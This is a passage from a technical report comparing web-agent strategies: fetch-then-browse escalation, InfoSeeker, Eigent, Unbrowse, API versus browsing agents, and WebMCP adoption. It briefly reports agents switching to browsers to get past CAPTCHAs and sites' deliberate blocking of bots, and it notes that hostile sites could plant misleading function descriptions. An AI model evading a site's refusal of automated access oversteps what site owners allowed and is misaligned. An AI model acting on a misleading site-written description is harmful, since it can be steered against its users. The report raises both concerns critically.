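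All these results come from one fairly cheap model, which also did at least some of the grading on four of the six benchmarks. They are also weak evidence about operating live websites, because WebArena-Verified uses self-hosted sites and an agent can answer WebWalkerQA's questions by following links. Fetch-then-Explore came second on WebWalkerQA and a distant last on WebArena-Verified, which is consistent with WebWalkerQA needing only link-following.

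### Fetching first and browsing when that fails

A simpler hybrid tries a search and a plain download first, and opens a browser only if they fail. Suppose the first attempt costs $c_f$, browsing costs $c_b$, and a share $q$ of tasks end up needing the browser. The average cost is then $c_f + q\,c_b$, which is less than the cost of always browsing when

$$q < 1 - \frac{c_f}{c_b}.$$

In the earlier cost example, with caching, the pipeline cost about 10 cents and the leaner browsing agent 38. At those prices, fetching first saves money if fewer than about 74% of tasks need the browser. If a quarter did, the average task would cost just under 20 cents, about half the cost of always browsing.

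This works only if the agent notices that the fetch has failed. An error page or an empty download is easy to detect, but a statistics page that loads normally and shows the wrong year is hard to detect because the text looks complete. A rule triggered only by errors would miss such cases, while SodiumAgent catches some of them by comparing the downloaded text with the rendered page.

*InfoSeeker* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that escalates in this way. A "host" model plans the work and sends each step to a "manager" for searching, browsing, files or code. The manager splits the step among cheaper "worker" models. If a login wall or a script keeps the search manager from the data, the manager is instructed to return whatever it has, recommend the browser, and list the addresses worth visiting. The host can then send the browsing manager to those pages.

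In one example, the question describes a Chinese historical drama and asks who the heroine's father was. The search manager identified the drama as *Zui Da Jin Zhi*, but CAPTCHAs and other blocks kept it from some sources. The browsing manager then opened the drama's Wikipedia article and found the answer, Emperor Daizong. In the published record, however, the host's plan already included the browser step, so this may not have been a true escalation.

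The host sent 24% of its steps to the browsing manager on the English part of WideSearch and 46% on BrowseComp-ZH. These figures include any steps that the host planned for the browser from the start, so they don't show how often fetching failed.

*InfoSeeker* does not separately test how much escalating to the browser helps. Its system filled in 12.5% of the English WideSearch tables without a mistake, compared with 6.0% for a single GPT-5.1 agent with the same tools, including the browser. The improvement therefore comes from how the system divides the work.

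Eigent, an open-source system, places fewer limits on when its browser agent browses. The agent starts with a Google search and can then open any of the results (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *EigentSearch-Q+*). With three GPT models, it consistently beat a search-only version across four sets of questions. With MiniMax M2.5, the search-only version did as well or better on two of the four.

The search-only agent couldn't open pages, so the gain with the GPT models may come from reading whole pages instead of snippets. A plain fetch tool might have produced much of it. Zhang and colleagues also added tools for planning searches and extracting details from long pages, which raised average accuracy by 3.8 points with GPT-5.1. Across the models, agents with these tools used about 1.4 times as many tokens.

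Web$hell reverses the order, loading pages in a browser first and trying a plain download only if the browser fails. Loading a page uses no model tokens, though compiling it took between about half a second and three seconds on average, on top of the loading time. Browsing uses many tokens when the model has to reread the page after every click, so an agent can render every page and still limit its token use if it clicks only when necessary.

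An agent that opens a browser after any failure may also bypass a website's deliberate refusal of automated visitors. In the *InfoSeeker* example, the agent switched to a browser because sites were blocking such visitors. Developers who want to respect these refusals would have to make the agent treat a "no bots" response differently from a script that failed to load.

Unbrowse calls the data service behind a website directly, which is faster than fetching pages, and uses a browser only as a fallback. According to Tham and colleagues, it first looks for a stored way to call the service, then checks a shared index of calls that other agents have discovered. If it finds neither, it opens a browser, records the site's network traffic, and adds what it learns to the index. The site's owner doesn't have to build anything, but never offered these services to outsiders and can change them without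 notice.

### Functions that websites offer

An *application programming interface* (API) is a set of functions that a website offers to other programs. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of API calls and browsing on WebArena. One task was to count a user's commits (saved changes) to a project on the code-hosting site. The browsing agent scrolled through the project's history until it ran out of steps, while an agent using the API got the number with three lines of code.

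They tested three agents with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed.

| Site | API functions | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 988 | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 53 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| All tasks, including those on two sites | | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

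The API agent's success rate was about 14 percentage points higher, or nearly double, although Steiner and colleagues cite it as 15% higher. Adding a browser to the API raised the success rate by less than a point on the first three sites, but by 21 points on shop administration and 33 on the forum, where the APIs lacked important functions. For example, no API function could delete a product's negative reviews, so the hybrid used the API to find the product's page and then deleted the reviews in the browser.

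Song and colleagues checked 100 tasks by hand and found that half were impossible with the API alone. The forum originally had only 18 API functions, so the researchers wrote 13 more, which doubled the API agent's score there. Without the new functions, the gains on the forum would probably have been smaller.

The API agents were also more expensive, mainly because the model had to read long descriptions of the available functions. Browsing cost about 10 cents per task, API calls $1.20, and the hybrid $1.40. But in Steiner and colleagues' later test, agents that called the shops' functions used fewer tokens than the browsing agent. The number of functions described to an agent may affect its cost as much as whether it calls functions or clicks through pages.

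### What the new standards remove

With MCP and NLWeb, which Steiner and colleagues also tested, an agent doesn't have to find a button or interpret a layout. An MCP server, which offers functions for the agent to call, normally runs separately from the website's pages. A newer proposal, WebMCP, puts those functions in the page itself.

A demonstration by Google Chrome Labs, *WebMCP*, uses a booking form. With WebMCP, the page gives the agent three functions instead of about 40 elements to interpret. To book a slot, the agent calls one of these functions with a date, a time, a name and an email address, and the page's own code makes the booking.

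Because the function runs in the open page, it can use the user's existing login, and the user can watch what happens. The site can also ask the user to confirm a purchase. Calling a function avoids missed clicks and menus that the agent can't operate. But the agent still needs a browser and, according to Google Chrome (2026), must visit a site to find out what functions it has.

Google expects WebMCP to make agents faster and more reliable, but Chrome's documentation gives no measurements. Agents would still need to trust the site, because the model chooses a function by reading a description that the site wrote, and a hostile site could write a misleading one.

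### Who builds them, and how many sites have them?

Each site has to provide the functions. For a simple form, developers can add labels to the existing HTML, but Google warns that complex sites will probably need new or reorganised code. Companies that serve many websites have begun doing this work for them.

Shopify's *Web MCP tools* states that every shop built with Liquid, the company's standard template system, has WebMCP functions that let an agent search the catalogue, manage the basket and move to the checkout. Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026) reported that Shopify added checkout functions in September 2026, which let an agent place the order after the buyer confirms it. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) announced that the company was building similar support for its merchants.

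In August, Cloudflare released a preview that adds a WebMCP connection to a site without changing its server, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI added WebMCP support to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app the same month. At launch, the feature required GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra and was unavailable on Enterprise plans, Search Engine Journal reported.

WebMCP is still an experimental community draft, not an official web standard, and its commands changed several times in 2026 (Nabors, 2026, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*). Chrome offers it as a trial that sites can join. Shopify notes that only Chromium-based browsers support it so far, which leaves out Safari and Firefox.

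Web Platform DX's *navigator.modelContext* reports that WebMCP is used on about 0.000% of page loads. The page is undated and uses an older name for the commands, so the figure may be out of date. Neither Shopify nor OpenAI seems to have published how often agents call the functions.

MCP is much more widespread, but mostly among software developers. *MCP-Eco* (2026) counted 78,302 projects that appear to be MCP servers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 functions on such servers and found that IT tools accounted for 90% of downloads from two large software libraries. Many of these projects connect an agent to code or databases, so the total is a poor guide to how many shops, newspapers or public agencies an agent can use through MCP. There seems to be no comparable count for NLWeb.

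Even when a site offers functions to agents, its owners choose which ones to include. A shop may let an agent search for kettles and fill a basket, but not sort the results by price or number of reviews. To sort them, the agent would still have to use the page's controls.
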